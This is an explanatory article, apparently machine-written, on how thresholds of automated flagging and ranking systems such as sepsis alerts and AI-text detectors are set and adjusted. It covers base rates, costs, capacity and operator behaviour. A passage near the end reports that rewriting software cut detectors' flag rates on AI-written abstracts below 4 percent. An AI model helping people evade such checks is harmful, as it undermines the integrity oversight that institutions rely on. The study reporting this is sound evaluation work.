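# How people set, monitor and correct the thresholds of automated flagging and ranking systems

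## What is a threshold, and who sets it?

Automated flagging and ranking systems are computer programs that give every case in a large stream a score and show the highest-scoring cases to a person. Hospitals use them to pick out patients who may be getting worse, banks to pick out suspicious payments, child welfare agencies to sort reports of neglect, and online platforms to find posts that break their rules. The score represents how likely a case is to be what the organisation is looking for, or how closely the case resembles it. The threshold is the score above which the system flags a case. Operators are the people who work with the flags, whether or not they can change the threshold.

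Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic medical records, offers hospitals a model for sepsis, for example. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early fluids and antibiotics lower the risk of death. The model's second version computes a new score between 0 and 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. Suppose a patient's score climbs from 22 to 27. If the hospital has set the threshold at 25, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment, but with a threshold of 30 no alert would appear for the same patient in the same condition.

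### Four outcomes, and the rates that follow from them

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues collected this model's scores for 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area while the system ran without sending alerts to staff, then calculated what a threshold of 25 would have done (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026 preprint). Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of the stays, so the base rate (the share of all cases that are real targets) was 3.3 percent.

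Every case now falls into one of four groups. *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, by Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, uses the standard names for them. A hit is a target that the system flags, and a miss is a target that it does not flag. A false alarm is a non-target that the system flags, and a correct rejection is a non-target that it does not flag. The rates for the Boston stays imply about 650 hits, 399 misses, 3,830 false alarms and 27,070 correct rejections.

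Four rates summarise those counts. Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the system flags (here 62 percent), and specificity is the share of non-targets that it leaves unflagged (87.6 percent). Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged cases that are real targets. It was 14.5 percent, so there were about six false alarms for every real target flagged. Negative predictive value, or NPV, is the share of unflagged cases that are not targets. It was 98.5 percent, but a hospital with no system could assume that no patient had sepsis and be right 96.7 percent of the time.

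The figures above depend on what counts as one case, which here is a whole hospital stay. Tuttle and colleagues also assessed the scores hour by hour, checking each time whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Measured this way, the PPV fell to about 4 percent, or 24 false alarms for each true one, which is closer to what a nurse on the ward would experience.

Round numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow. Take 10,000 cases, of which 100 are real targets. At a certain threshold the system flags about 75 of the 100 and misses about 25. It also flags about 889 of the 9,900 non-targets and correctly leaves about 9,011 alone. Operators therefore receive about 964 flags, of which about 7.7 percent are right. (Before rounding there are slightly fewer than 74.5 hits, hence 7.7 and not 7.8.)

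These counts are based on a model that Botzer and colleagues take from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. The non-targets' scores form one bell curve, and the targets' scores form another, further to the right, that overlaps it. In this example the curves have the same width, their peaks are two standard deviations apart, and the threshold is 1.342 standard deviations above the non-targets' average. Moving the threshold to the right reduces false alarms but increases misses, and moving it to the left does the reverse. Because the curves overlap, no threshold eliminates both, and the best one depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

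Now leave the system and its threshold exactly as they are and change only how common the targets are.

| Real targets among 10,000 cases | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 5 | 896 | 9,084 | 1.6% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 75 | 25 | 889 | 9,011 | 7.7% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 745 | 255 | 808 | 8,192 | 48% | 97% |

The system catches about three quarters of the targets in every row, so sensitivity has not moved, and neither has specificity. PPV runs from under 2 percent to nearly half. The formula, which follows from Bayes's theorem, shows why:

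PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

When targets are rare, false alarms far outnumber correct flags. A vendor can accurately report a system's sensitivity from a trial in which one case in ten was a target, but if only one in 500 of the buyer's cases is a target, nearly every flag will still be wrong.

Botzer and colleagues point out that sensitivity stays stable only if the two curves stay where they are. In the Boston data, the curves differed between age groups. Among patients under 34, of whom 0.7 percent developed sepsis, the threshold of 25 gave a sensitivity of 35 percent and a specificity of 99 percent. Among patients over 69, the base rate was ten times as high, sensitivity rose to 67 percent and specificity fell to 68 percent. PPV was lower in the older group (13.7 against 22.9 percent) despite the higher base rate,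 because nearly a third of the older patients without sepsis also scored 25 or more. The youngest group had only 54 cases of sepsis, so its figures are rough, but the same threshold was clearly stricter for younger patients than for older ones.

*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) explains that a model's sensitivity depends on the threshold used. Its example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. With a threshold of 6 percent, ADNEX has a sensitivity of 98 percent and a specificity of 61 percent. With a threshold of 50 percent, its sensitivity is 76 percent and its specificity is 90 percent, so a reported sensitivity means little without its threshold.

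### Two faults that share the name "miscalibration"

People call a system miscalibrated both when its scores are wrong and when its scores are fine but its threshold is in the wrong place. It helps to distinguish these two problems.

A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of the outcome. In an example from Wynants and colleagues, a predicted cancer risk of 30 percent means that we should expect 30 malignancies among 100 women with that prediction. If only ten turned up, the scores would be miscalibrated in the strict sense. A threshold can be badly set even when every score is calibrated. It is badly set if another available threshold would do less harm through misses and false alarms.

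van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, produced both faults from the same data. They built models to predict ovarian cancer in premenopausal women, about a fifth of whom had malignant tumours. Trained on the data as they stood, the models gave well-calibrated probabilities. Cut at 0.5, though, these good scores caught only about 30 percent of the cancers, with a specificity of 96 percent. That is a badly set threshold, at least for anyone who minds missing cancers more than referring healthy women, and the cure was simple. When the researchers lowered the cut to 0.192, the share of malignancies in the training data, sensitivity rose to around 70 percent and specificity fell to the seventies.

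They also trained models on artificially balanced data, for instance by removing women with benign tumours from the data until the two groups were equal in size. Many developers do this because they believe rare outcomes need correcting for. The resulting models ranked the women about as well as before but greatly overstated everyone's risk. With a threshold of 0.5, they had about the same sensitivity and specificity as the calibrated models had at the lower threshold.

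Moving the threshold can correct a badly placed cutoff, but only as well as the system ranks cases. It can also compensate for scores that are all too high, if someone chooses the new threshold by looking at outcomes instead of taking the scores at face value. The scores themselves stay wrong, so a doctor who reads "50 percent" to a patient from an inflated model misinforms her wherever the threshold is. A clinic that decides on a threshold of 30 percent without checking outcomes, and applies it to inflated scores, will refer far too many women. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues calculated that, in the ovarian data, such a clinic would have done better to refer nobody.

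Correcting the inflated scores but leaving the cut at 0.5 would also fail. Sensitivity would fall back to roughly 30 percent, because the inflation had been compensating for the bad threshold. If the scores run too high for one group of people and too low for another, no single threshold can fix them, and the developer needs separate thresholds or better scores. If the model ranks badly, the developer needs a better model, because changing the threshold won't help.

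Epic's sepsis score does not quite fit this scheme. Tuttle and colleagues note that it is not an absolute probability, so a score of 25 does not mean that a quarter of patients with that score will develop sepsis. The practical question for such a score is where to set the threshold, though an operator may well read a number between 0 and 100 as a percentage.

### A ranked list has a cut-off too

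Some systems raise no alarm. They return a candidate list, ranked from highest to lowest, and a person examines it from the top, as police investigators do after a face search. These systems still have a threshold, which is the point where the person stops. An investigator who looks at 40 names will miss a target in 41st place.

Sometimes the number of available staff determines the threshold in advance. *Predicting HIV viral non-suppression in Uganda* describes two thresholds for the same risk scores, which estimate how likely it is that a patient's treatment is not suppressing the virus. The "screening-first" threshold is low enough to flag at least 95 percent of the patients with unsuppressed virus in the training data, however many others it also flags. The "capacity-first" threshold is the 95th percentile of risk, so it flags roughly one patient in twenty.

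A cut-off set by capacity behaves differently from a fixed score when the base rate changes. If staff can read only the top 500 of the 10,000 cases in the example above, they will find about 62 of the 100 targets. If the number of targets rises to 1,000, the top 500 will include about 395 of them. The list will look much better to staff because most of the cases they read are now targets, but the share of all targets they find will have fallen from about 62 percent to under 40 percent.

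### Three places where someone sets the cut-off

The first threshold a system has is the developer's default. scikit-learn, a widely used free library for machine learning, turns probabilities into yes-or-no answers at a threshold of 0.5 unless the programmer changes it. The library's own documentation, *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, says this rule is not ideal for most uses. It separates the statistical problem of predicting a probability from the decision about what to do, and gives an insurance example in which the best threshold by the company's own measure is around 0.02. The library's tool for tuning the threshold also has a default goal, which is to maximize balanced accuracy, a measure that weighs sensitivity and specificity equally, unless the user chooses another. Epic's threshold of 25 is a weaker default, which the company recommended for a first evaluation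 while leaving the final choice to each health system.

That choice is the institution's configuration, and there are good reasons to make it locally. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed Epic's sepsis model at four American health systems, each of which had first tuned it to its own patients (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta one of 37. At thresholds with this sensitivity, PPV ranged from 13 to 26 percent across the four systems. By August 2025, according to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the model, and a threshold copied from one of them to another could perform quite differently there. An institution may also want different thresholds for different departments. Aquino, writing in the trade magazine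 CAP Today, described a hospital that set its sepsis alert at 6 percent in the emergency department and 8 percent on the inpatient wards.

The last cut-off is the operator's response criterion, the amount of evidence he or she wants before acting. Operators have one even if they can't change the machine's settings. It differs after a flag and after silence, as it should, because each changes the chance of a real target. In the example of 10,000 cases, a flag raises that chance from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 13, while silence lowers it to fewer than 3 in 1,000. Some operators can also adjust the machine. *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) mentions a breast-cancer detection aid with nine combinations of settings. It adds that adjustable thresholds let an organisation pass some of the responsibility for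 failures on to its users.

Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, gave the two responses separate names. Compliance is acting when the system flags. Reliance is holding back when it is silent. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, show how to measure them. Students judged from the length of bars on a screen whether a product was faulty, at first alone and then with a red or green cue from an imperfect alarm system. From each student's hits and false alarms the researchers calculated a criterion, *c*, which is higher the more evidence the person demands before calling a product faulty:

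*c* = −½ × (*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate))

Here *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. Compliance is how far *c* falls after a red cue, compared with working alone, and reliance is how far it rises after a green one. A student whose *c* is 0 when working alone, −0.4 after a red cue and 0.3 after a green one has a compliance of 0.4 and a reliance of 0.3.

*From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* stresses that both terms describe behaviour without specifying its cause. A nurse who doesn't respond to an alert may distrust the system or may be busy with another patient, and compliance is low in both cases.

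The effective threshold, the point at which somebody actually does something, depends on the default, the configuration and the operator's criterion together. Gadala and colleagues therefore treat the tool and the person as a single system and judge it by the person's final decision. The effective threshold can be far from the number in the settings. At the hospital in CAP Today, staff were responding to perhaps 50 to 60 percent of sepsis alerts within 30 minutes. If operators in the example acted on 55 percent of their flags, chosen without regard to which were right, and never acted without a flag, they would reach about 41 of the 100 targets, although the system flags 75. Operators who can tell good flags from bad would do better. Lowering the configured threshold might not help those who can't. Gadala and colleagues observe that a smoke alarm that reacts to the faintest wisp of smoke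 may teach a household to ignore it, so that more fires go unnoticed than with a less sensitive alarm.

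## Where should the threshold sit?

The best threshold depends on how well the scores separate targets from non-targets, how common the targets are, and how much harm each kind of error does. Signal detection theory combines these in one formula, which we can derive by considering a single case.

### Deriving the rule

Take a case whose score gives it a probability *p* of being a target. Each of the four outcomes has a value *V*, which may be negative. If the system flags the case, the average result is *p* × *V*(hit) + (1 − *p*) × *V*(false alarm). If the system leaves it alone, the average result is *p* × *V*(miss) + (1 − *p*) × *V*(correct rejection). Setting one average against the other and rearranging, flagging is the better choice when

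*p* / (1 − *p*) > (*V*(correct rejection) − *V*(false alarm)) / (*V*(hit) − *V*(miss))

The top of the right-hand fraction is how much worse a false alarm is than a correct rejection, or C_FA for short. The bottom is how much worse a miss is than a hit, or C_miss. For calibrated scores, the rule is therefore to flag a case when

*p* > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, derive the same cut-off for a volunteer who has to say which of two objects is brighter.

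Many scores are not probabilities, and for these the rule needs a likelihood ratio: how many times more common a given score is among targets than among non-targets. On the two bell curves, it is the height of the targets' curve divided by the height of the non-targets' curve. By Bayes's theorem, *p* / (1 − *p*) equals the likelihood ratio times *P* / (1 − *P*), where *P* is the base rate. Substituting this into the inequality gives the best likelihood ratio at the cut-off:

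best ratio = ((1 − *P*) / *P*) × (*V*(correct rejection) − *V*(false alarm)) / (*V*(hit) − *V*(miss))

The ratio rises as targets become rarer, which pushes the threshold up, and falls as misses become more costly, which pulls it down.

### What the best threshold looks like from the operator's chair

The threshold in the example of 10,000 cases and 100 targets, 1.342 standard deviations above the non-targets' average, came from this formula. Suppose a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, and correct decisions do none. The best ratio is then 99 × 1/50 = 1.98. For two bell curves of equal width whose peaks are *d′* standard deviations apart, the threshold with that ratio is ln(1.98) / *d′* + *d′* / 2, which is 1.342 when *d′* = 2. Equivalently, the system should flag any case with more than a 1 in 51 chance of being a target.

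| Cut-off (standard deviations above the non-targets' average) | Flags | Share of flags that are right | Targets caught | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everyone | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 9,900 |
| 0.99 | 1,675 | 5% | 84 | 2,374 |
| 1.34 (best) | 964 | 7.7% | 75 | 2,165 |
| 1.69 | 511 | 12% | 62 | 2,343 |
| 2.90 | 37 | 50% | 18 | 4,098 |
| 3.30 | 15 | 67% | 10 | 4,519 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | – | 0 | 5,000 |

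A threshold of 1.34 does the least harm on these scores, yet twelve of every thirteen flags it produces are wrong. Someone who reads those flags all day could reasonably conclude that the system is broken and ask for a higher threshold. Raising it to about 2.9 would make half the flags right and leave operators only 37 to read. But they would catch 18 targets instead of 75, and the total harm would nearly double to about 4,100 units. The flags would still look much better to operators, because the 82 missed targets would not appear among them.

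Botzer and colleagues list simpler rules that leave out part of the formula. One maximises the share of correct decisions and ignores costs, so its ratio is (1 − *P*) / *P*, or 99 in the example, which gives the cut-off of 3.3 in the table. The system is then right 99.05 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for a system that never flagged anything. Laplace's rule ignores the base rate instead, treating targets and non-targets as equally likely. Its ratio is 0.02, which would put the cut-off below the non-targets' average and flag about 8,300 of the 10,000 cases.

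### Who says a miss is fifty times as bad?

The obvious objection is that nobody knows how to weigh the two kinds of error, such as how many unnecessary courses of antibiotics are as bad as one untreated case of sepsis. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on radiotherapy for breast cancer, states that the benefit of a true positive and the harm of a false one are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. Weighing the errors also takes moral judgement as well as calculation, because a missed case of sepsis harms a patient, while a false alarm mostly takes up a nurse's time.

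This is a serious objection to presenting a threshold as the output of a formula. But an organisation makes the judgement even if it doesn't mean to, because any threshold on a calibrated score implies how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. A threshold of *p* is best only if a miss is (1 − *p*) / *p* times as bad as a false alarm. The usual software default of 0.5 treats them as equally bad. The 6 percent threshold for the ovarian tumour model ADNEX treats a missed cancer as about 16 times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold of 0.192 in van den Goorbergh and colleagues' ovarian data treats it as about four times as bad. Balanced accuracy, the default goal of scikit-learn's tuning tool, implies a ratio that changes with the base rate. When 1 percent of cases are targets, maximising balanced accuracy treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

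People who would never agree on a price for a missed cancer may still be able to say whether they would refer 16 healthy women to find one more cancer. The formula uses only this ratio, and an approximate value is enough.

Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006 to judge a model without fixing a single ratio. It begins with the threshold probability, the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor or patient would want to act. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the formula for what a model achieves at that threshold, its net benefit:

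net benefit = sensitivity × base rate − (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) × *w*

Here *w* is the odds at the threshold probability, which is the same as C_FA / C_miss, so each false alarm counts as a fraction *w* of a hit. In the example *w* is 1/50, so the 889 false alarms cancel about 18 of the 74.5 hits. That leaves a net benefit of 57 per 10,000 cases, which is as good as finding 57 targets with no false alarms.

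A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities, next to the results of treating everyone and treating no one. As *Decision curve analysis* explains, the threshold probability determines both which cases count as positive and how heavily false alarms weigh, so each point on the curve represents a person with different priorities. For the example, three such people would see the following net benefits per 10,000 cases:

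| One miss is as bad as | Threshold probability | Use the system | Flag everyone | Flag nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 false alarms | 9.1% | 28 | −890 | 0 |
| 50 false alarms | 2.0% | 57 | −98 | 0 |
| 200 false alarms | 0.5% | 78 | 51 | 0 |

All three should want the system, although they would set its threshold differently. Whether to use a system at all is often a more urgent question than where to set it, and the usual statistics may not answer it. *Decision curve analysis* mentions a comparison by Nam and colleagues of two models that predict prostate cancer on biopsy. One ranked the men better but was somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor cannot tell from those two facts alone which model to use, or whether to use either. Net benefit takes both ranking and calibration into account.

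### How much does a wrong threshold cost?

Disagreement over how much worse a miss is than a false alarm matters less than it seems, because total harm changes slowly near the best threshold. In the example, someone who thought a miss was 25 times as bad as a false alarm would set the threshold 0.35 higher than someone who said 50, and someone who said 100 would set it 0.35 lower. If the true figure is 50, the higher threshold results in 8 percent more harm than the best one, and the lower threshold results in 10 percent more.

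Decision theorists call it a flat maximum when moving a threshold somewhat away from its best setting makes little difference to the expected payoff. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards noted in 1973 that researchers had already rediscovered it, "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times". They studied it in laboratory tasks where volunteers decide whether a faint signal is present and earn money for being right. When half the trials had a signal and volunteers earned the same for correctly reporting its presence or absence, setting the threshold one standard deviation from the best one reduced expected earnings by about 10 percent or less.

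That percentage understates the loss, as von Winterfeldt and Edwards partly acknowledge, because a volunteer who ignored the signal and tossed a coin would still be right half the time. If the curves are two standard deviations apart, the best cut-off gives 84 percent right answers, and a cut-off one standard deviation away from it gives 74 percent. The best cut-off therefore gains 34 percentage points over coin-tossing, and the misplaced one loses 10 of those points, nearly a third.

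Moving the threshold away from its best position also matters much more when targets are rare and misses do serious harm. In the example of 10,000 cases, setting it one standard deviation too high raises the total loss from errors by about 50 percent, and setting it one standard deviation too low raises the loss by nearly 80 percent. Small errors in the threshold do little harm, but an organisation that copies a threshold from a very different population may be making a large one.

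Because cost changes little near the optimum, a team can choose its threshold for other reasons. Raising the threshold from 1.34 to 1.69 nearly halves the number of flags, from 964 to 511, and increases cost by 8 percent, which a short-staffed team might well accept. But the same flatness means that people learn little from experience about where the best threshold is. This may be one reason why they adapt well to unequal base rates but poorly to unequal payoffs, as Maddox (2002) reports in *Toward a unified theory of decision criterion learning in perceptual categorization*.

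### When a person decides after the flag

So far the flag has been the final decision. The best threshold changes when an operator has the last word.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this arrangement for flight decks, power-plant control rooms and automated factories. They modelled the alarm and the operator as two detectors that watch the same process through noisy and partly overlapping information. Designers usually choose the setting that gives the alarm the best hit and false-alarm rates on its own. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting does not give the best combined performance of alarm and operator, and that designers could gain a lot by taking the operator's workload into account.

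Suppose an operator checks every flag in the example, recognises 90 percent of the targets among them and dismisses 90 percent of the false alarms. Each check adds a loss of a tenth of a unit, and a false alarm adds a full unit only if the operator acts on it. Because flagging a non-target now adds less loss on average, the system should flag any case with more than about a 0.44 percent chance of being a target, down from nearly 2 percent. The threshold falls from 1.34 to 0.59, and the number of flags rises from 964 to about 2,840. The total loss is about 1,415 units, compared with 1,835 if the same operator worked with the old threshold.

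That gain depends on the operator staying just as careful with three times as many flags. If the share of flagged targets the operator recognises fell from 90 to 70 percent, the cost at the lower threshold would be about 2,335 units, which is higher than at the original threshold. The best setting could therefore be higher or lower than the best setting for the alarm alone, depending on how operators respond to more flags.

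### When there isn't enough capacity

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what else the staff could have been doing. If a nurse has time for every flagged patient, an unnecessary check wastes a few minutes. If the nurse can see only 20 of them, an unnecessary check may keep another patient from getting one they needed.

Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) model this problem in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*. In their model, flagging someone makes them more likely to request a service, or makes staff more likely to provide it, but some people who were not flagged also request it. The number of places is fixed, and when requests exceed it, places are assigned at random. The aim is to serve as many of the people who need the service as possible.

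Their worked example has 100 people and 20 places in the service. Each person requests the service with probability 0.6 if the system flags them and 0.1 if it doesn't. The value of serving a person is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the algorithm ranks everyone perfectly.

| Share flagged | Expected requests | From flagged people | Total value of those served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 15 | 6 | 9.75 |
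| Top 20% | 20 | 12 | 14.0 |
| Top 30% | 25 | 18 | 14.2 |
| Top 40% | 30 | 24 | 14.0 |

The totals in the last column follow from the average values that Chan and colleagues give for each group. Flagging only the top 10 percent leaves five places empty. Flagging the top 20 percent fills every place exactly, but flagging 30 percent and turning some people away is slightly better, because a larger share of requests then comes from people who need the service and fewer places go to low-need people. Beyond 30 percent, the newly flagged people need the service less and begin to take places from those who need it more. The total again changes little near its maximum, except where flagging fewer people leaves places unused.

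The general solution is to calculate two thresholds and use the lower one. The first produces just enough requests to fill the places, and the second gives the highest average value per place. In the example, the best policy with 40 places is to flag 60 percent of people, and with 10 places it is still to flag 30 percent. If nobody requests the service without a flag, only filling the places matters.

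Chan and colleagues then simulated sepsis alerts using records of 85,160 patient encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. In the simulation, one physician assistant was responsible for 200 patients and had time to check 10 to 100 of them per shift. With fixed thresholds that flagged the top 20 or 40 percent of patients, the assistant reached up to 40 percent fewer sepsis cases than with the best threshold for the same capacity.

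In the simulation, the model that ranked patients better overall found fewer sepsis cases when capacity was low. Ranking is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen target has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-target. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.826, and a model the researchers trained themselves had 0.806. When the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, the researchers' model found 13 percent more sepsis cases on average, and up to 22.8 percent more. The AUC averages over every possible threshold, but a hospital with so little capacity uses only a narrow range of them.

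These results come from a simulation, and some of its inputs are uncertain. The probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6 are estimates made with a clinician at the hospital system, not measurements from the wards. The results also depend on random allocation. If staff always served the highest-scoring requests first, the best policy in the model could be to flag everybody and rely on the ranking. Chan and colleagues found that their rule stayed close to the best threshold when staff followed the ranking only some of the time, which is probably more realistic.

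### Two thresholds instead of one

An organisation can also set two thresholds. The system rejects cases that score below the lower one and accepts those above the upper one, and people review the rest. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) looked for the best pair of thresholds when reviewers have time for only a certain share of cases.

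If all errors are equally bad, the review band should be centred on a probability of 0.5. Without review, the system's decision on a case with probability *p* is wrong with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller. This chance of error is highest at 0.5, so review is worth most there. Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 cases at a time, with scores clustered near 0 and 1, and tried 900 pairs of thresholds. They measured success by F1, which combines PPV and sensitivity into one number with a maximum of 1. When people reviewed 20 percent of cases, the best pair reached an F1 of about 0.93, and further review improved it less and less.

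Muric and Minton then applied the method to their company's own system for deciding whether two records describe the same thing. They estimated that reviewing fewer than 3 percent of pairs would give an F1 above 0.985. They had no correct answers for those records, so they calculated the F1 by assuming that the system's probabilities were calibrated and that reviewers never made mistakes. This makes it weaker evidence than an F1 measured against correct answers.

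The band also moves a long way from the middle when misses and false alarms do unequal harm. Suppose that, in the example of 10,000 cases, reviewers are perfect and each review costs a tenth of a unit. A review is worthwhile if it costs less than the expected harm of letting the system decide. The lower threshold is 0.1/50, or 0.2 percent, if a miss does 50 units of harm, and the upper threshold is 90 percent if a false alarm does 1 unit. About 4,300 cases fall between the two, and only about one case scores above 90 percent. When targets are rare and misses are very harmful, the upper threshold affects almost no cases, and the design becomes an ordinary alarm with a very low cut-off.

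### What no threshold can fix

In the same example, weaker scores raise the cost even at the best threshold. With the two curves one standard deviation apart instead of two, the lowest possible cost rises from 2,165 units to about 4,035, roughly the cost of the badly set threshold of 2.9 with the better scores. At half a standard deviation it is about 4,865, only slightly less than the 5,000 units it costs to flag nobody.

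Detectors of AI-written text have a related problem: their scores separate the wrong things. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) took 642 abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. A language model produced three versions of each: one polished from the abstract alone, one polished with access to the whole article, and one written from scratch based on the article. The researchers ran all of them through two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero.

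By the usual measure, the detectors did well. For papers from 2013 to 2015, before such writing tools were common, Pangram separated original abstracts from polished ones with an AUC of 0.98 and GPTZero with 0.92. At a threshold of 0.5 neither flagged a single original. The results were worse for papers from 2023 to 2025, and moving the threshold hardly changed them:

| Detector | Threshold | Originals flagged | Polished abstracts flagged | All AI versions missed |
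|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.4 | 15.8% | 85.1% | 10.5% |
| Pangram | 0.6 | 14.9% | 79.8% | 13.8% |
| GPTZero | 0.4 | 10.1% | 49.4% | 37.6% |
| GPTZero | 0.6 | 8.6% | 48.2% | 38.6% |

The flagged originals may not all be false alarms, since some of the scientists may have used AI. But a university that allows students to polish their own writing with AI needs a detector that ignores polished abstracts and flags wholly generated ones. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged 80 percent of the recent polished abstracts and 97 percent of those the model had written from the article. At 0.6, it still flagged four in five of the polished ones. The score reflects traces of a language model in the wording, and Karr and colleagues point out that it cannot show how much of the thinking was the author's.

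A student who wants to hide the use of AI can also lower the scores. When the researchers ran the AI versions through Undetectable AI, a program that rewrites text to avoid detection, both detectors flagged fewer than 4 percent of them at a threshold of 0.5. For the recent papers, Pangram's average score fell to between 0.03 and 0.04, so even a threshold of 0.1 could flag no more than 40 percent of the rewritten texts.

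## What do people do when they can set the threshold themselves?

Some systems let operators move the threshold. The argument for this is that operators know things a developer can't, such as how many cases the team has time to check this week or how much harm a miss would do to a particular patient. But operators have to turn that knowledge into a setting, and researchers have tested how well people do this. Most of the tests gave students simple simulated tasks in which the researchers could calculate the best threshold and compare it with each student's choice.

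### A production line with an adjustable alarm

In the first of two experiments by Botzer and colleagues, 72 industrial engineering students decided whether to produce or discard each item on a simulated production line. They saw a cue instead of the item itself. The cue turned red if the measured density of the raw material was above a threshold and green if it was below. The students set the threshold by moving a line along a bar. Each batch had 40 items, and they could move the line again after every ten.

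Students lost no points for correct decisions. In some batches they lost 120 points for a miss (producing a faulty item) and 50 for a false alarm (discarding a good one), and in others these penalties were reversed. Either 15 or 85 percent of the items were faulty. Every student worked through all four combinations of penalties and fault rate, and the screen always displayed both. A third of the students had no other information. Another third could also see the sensitivity and specificity of any threshold they were considering, and the rest could see its positive and negative predictive values (PPV and NPV).

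These conditions were easier than those in most workplaces. The students learned after every decision whether they had been right and how many points they had lost, and they earned more money for a better total. The cue was also their only information about each case. Most operators examine the case themselves, which shifts the best threshold and makes it harder to find.

| Information besides fault rate and costs | Average points per item, first experiment | Average points per item, second experiment |
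|---|---|---|
| None | −11.75 | −12.76 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | −9.87 | −9.5 |
| PPV and NPV | −8.67 | −7.48 |

Students who saw PPV and NPV lost the fewest points in both experiments. In the first, the only statistically significant difference was between them and the students with no extra information. In the second, which had 57 students, both groups with extra information did significantly better than the group without. All three groups spent about the same time on each setting, so the better results did not come from taking longer.

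Botzer and colleagues recorded each threshold as the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio, the quantity given by the formula for the best threshold. On this scale, 0 is the point where the two bell curves cross, and the best settings for the four batches were −2.6, −0.9, 0.9 and 2.6. When the fault rate changed, the students moved the threshold by 1.9 units on average instead of the optimal 3.5. When the costs changed, they moved it by less than 0.5 units instead of the optimal 1.7. Those who saw PPV and NPV adjusted almost perfectly to the fault rate but hardly at all to the costs.

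The second experiment compared the two kinds of change directly. In the starting batch, 30 percent of items were faulty, and the penalty was 120 points for a false alarm and 50 for a miss. The researchers then changed either the fault rate or the false-alarm penalty, each by an amount that required lowering the threshold by the same 2.6 units.

| What changed | Best move | Average move by students who saw PPV and NPV | Average move by students who saw sensitivity and specificity |
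|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty items rose from 30% to 85% | 2.6 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| The cost of a false alarm fell from 120 points to 9 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Showing people PPV and NPV helped a great deal when the base rate changed, but not at all when the costs changed. An organisation that wants its staff to take the harm of a miss seriously can't rely on showing them those two figures.

Wrong thresholds seem to explain only a small part of the points lost by students who saw PPV and NPV in the first experiment. The rates in the paper imply that the two curves were about 2.5 standard deviations apart. With that separation, a student who always used the best threshold and always followed the cue would have lost about 5 points per item. A student who always followed the cue but used the average thresholds of the PPV and NPV group would have lost only about 5.5, because harm changes slowly near the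 best setting. The group actually lost 8.67.

Even at the same fault rate, the students' thresholds varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2 units, which is more than the whole adjustment that the costs called for. The students also went against the cue in 5 to 10 percent of their decisions, although they had no other information and would have done best to follow it every time. An organisation that lets each operator choose a threshold has to accept this variation, even if the average is sensible.

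### Aiming for 95 percent

Psychologists had known for decades that people move their response criterion in the right direction but not far enough. They call this "sluggish beta", after the symbol for the likelihood ratio at the criterion. But in the older experiments, researchers inferred the criterion from people's hits and false alarms, and people never saw what a different criterion would have done. Botzer and colleagues thought that people might choose better if they could see the consequences of each setting.

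The students' explanations suggest why this only partly worked. When the researchers asked how they had chosen their thresholds, students commonly said they had looked for a point where they could be about 95 percent sure of one kind of result and about 85 percent sure of the other. Botzer and colleagues turned this into a model in which people hold one rate near 95 percent and keep the other above roughly 80 percent, and the model fits the average settings well. When faults were rare, students who saw PPV and NPV chose thresholds with an NPV of 95 percent, and when faults were common they chose thresholds with a PPV of 94 or 95 percent, whatever the errors cost.

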